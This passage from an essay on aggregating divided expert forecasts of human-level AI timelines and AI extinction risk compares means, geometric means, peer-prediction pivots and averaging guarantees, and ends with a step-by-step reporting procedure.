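Groups that misjudge each other cause a different problem. In 2016, researchers trained in Asia forecast HLMI in 30 years, and those trained in North America forecast it in 74. If two equally large groups gave these forecasts, their mean would be 52 years, but the neutral pivot would depend entirely on what the groups believed about each other.

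| What each group expects the mean to be | Mean peer prediction | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups expect 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Each group assumes that everyone agrees with it (30 and 74) | 52 | 52 |
| Asia expects 52, North America expects 74 | 63 | 30 |
| Asia expects 30, North America expects 52 | 41 | 74 |

In the last two rows, the pivot moves all the way to the forecast of the group that understands the other. This would be right if people who knew other researchers' opinions also knew more about HLMI. But many of the respondents trained in Asia were studying or working elsewhere by then, and they may have known other researchers' views only for that reason. The pivot would then favor the earlier date because of where people worked. Such mistakes are likely, since many respondents in 2016 and 2023 didn't realize how much researchers disagreed.

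The surprisingly popular rule is vulnerable in the same way. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which about half of the students were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of others would, and those who refused predicted 30%. The average prediction was about 46%, so agreeing was surprisingly popular, but only because the refusers' predictions were further off.

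### The case for keeping the groups separate

One objection to all these methods is that a pooled figure may represent nobody's view. For the two sides of the 2023 debate, for example, the mean of 10.1% is about half the concerned group's median and 84 times the skeptics' median.

Pooling can also hide how much a decision depends on the choice of formula. Suppose a government would fund a program only if the risk of human extinction from AI were above 1.5%. The experts' forecast of 3% would justify the program, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. The mean of the two, 1.7%, would justify it, but the geometric mean, 1.1%, would not. The analyst's choice of formula would then settle a question on which the two groups disagree, and the government may never learn that there was a choice. If the threshold were 0.1%, both forecasts would justify the program and pooling would be unnecessary.

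The data behind a set of forecasts also limits how much information any combination of them can contain. *Kairosis* (2024) argues that forecasters on the website Metaculus, like jurors who all hear the same evidence, draw on parts of the same inconclusive data.

Reporting each group's forecast separately, with its reasons, keeps information that a pooled figure such as 10.1% omits. For example, the two sides of the 2023 debate disagreed partly about how soon AI would become powerful. Readers can compare each side's reasons with newer evidence, such as the earlier dates that superforecasters now give for artificial general intelligence.

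This objection is stronger for a single probability than for a date. Averaging the two regions' HLMI curves produces a wide curve that includes both the early and the late dates, so it still shows much of the disagreement. Averaging 3% and 0.38% produces 1.7%, which doesn't show that the forecasts differed.

### What averaging guarantees

People who have to act on the forecasts will pool them anyway, if only implicitly. A government that chooses one level of spending on AI safety behaves as if the risk had some particular size. If it has no pooling rule, it may follow whichever group advised it last.

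Averaging also offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing who is right. Neyman and Roughgarden use the example of a meteorologist whose three equally trusted weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami, for a mean of 35%. The table compares the mean's Brier score with the average score from picking one model at random (lower is better).

| Outcome | Random model | Mean of the models | Gain from averaging |
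|---|---|---|---|
| The hurricane hits | 0.4875 | 0.4225 | 0.065 |
| The hurricane misses | 0.1875 | 0.1225 | 0.065 |

Averaging the three forecasts gives a lower squared error than the forecasts have on average. The gain equals the variance of the forecasts whatever the outcome, so averaging helps most when they disagree most. With a logarithmic score, the gain from taking the geometric mean is also the same whatever the outcome.

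This gain is relative to choosing a model at random, though. Anyone who knew which model was best would do better to use it, and if all three are badly wrong, the mean will be too. The gain is also tiny for rare events. Averaging 3% and 0.38% improves the Brier score by only 0.0002.

Another advantage of simple averages is that they don't require a theory of how people arrived at their forecasts. In an example from *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024), one doctor tells a patient she has a 70% chance of having a disease, and another, using a different test, tells her 60%. About 15% of people have the disease. Assuming the tests are independent, the combined chance is 95% if both doctors took the 15% into account and 38% if both ignored it. The simple average of 65% is off by about 30 points in either case, but someone who used the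 formula for the wrong case would be off by 57.

Kong and colleagues then collected forecasts from real people, who varied widely in how much they used the base rate. Over the whole sample, the simple average was more accurate than the formulas designed to correct for how people use the base rate. Forecasts of extinction pose the same difficulty, because the two sides don't even agree on which base rate applies.

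It is probably best to publish both the group forecasts and a simple pooled figure. The pooled figure gives planners a reasonable default, and the group forecasts show them how much depends on using it.

### A procedure for a survey divided by group

1. Start with the wording check. If the gap disappears under one wording, find out what respondents thought the question meant before pooling anything.
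2. Use each person's probabilities or full curve instead of a single date. Work out a separate forecast for each group, and note how many people it rests on.
3. Apply the accuracy, movers, exchange and interest checks as far as the evidence allows.
4. Decide what the pooled figure is for. To describe the opinion of a field, weight the groups by their share of its members. To estimate the truth, start with equal weights for groups whose errors are likely to be unrelated, and merge groups that probably share their errors.
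5. Adjust the weights only as far as results on similar questions justify, and count results with a common cause as one. If every group has missed in the same direction, correct for that before comparing them.
6. Use peer predictions only if the survey asked for them and the groups know each other's views about equally well.
7. For a probability, calculate both the mean and the geometric mean of odds. For a date, average the curves. If the two figures for a probability would lead to different decisions, report both.
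8. Widen the range using the spread between groups and the multiplier for the number of groups. State that the range leaves out any error that all the groups share.
9. Put the group forecasts next to the pooled one, with each group's main reasons and the evidence that would change its mind.

The result for the 2022 extinction question could be reported this briefly: "Superforecasters gave 0.38% and AI experts gave 3%. Pooling the two with equal weights gives between 1.1% and 1.7%. Giving the experts more weight for their better record on AI progress raises the forecast to 2.3%. A follow-up study found that people on the two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will become powerful and how many things must go wrong for humanity to die out."
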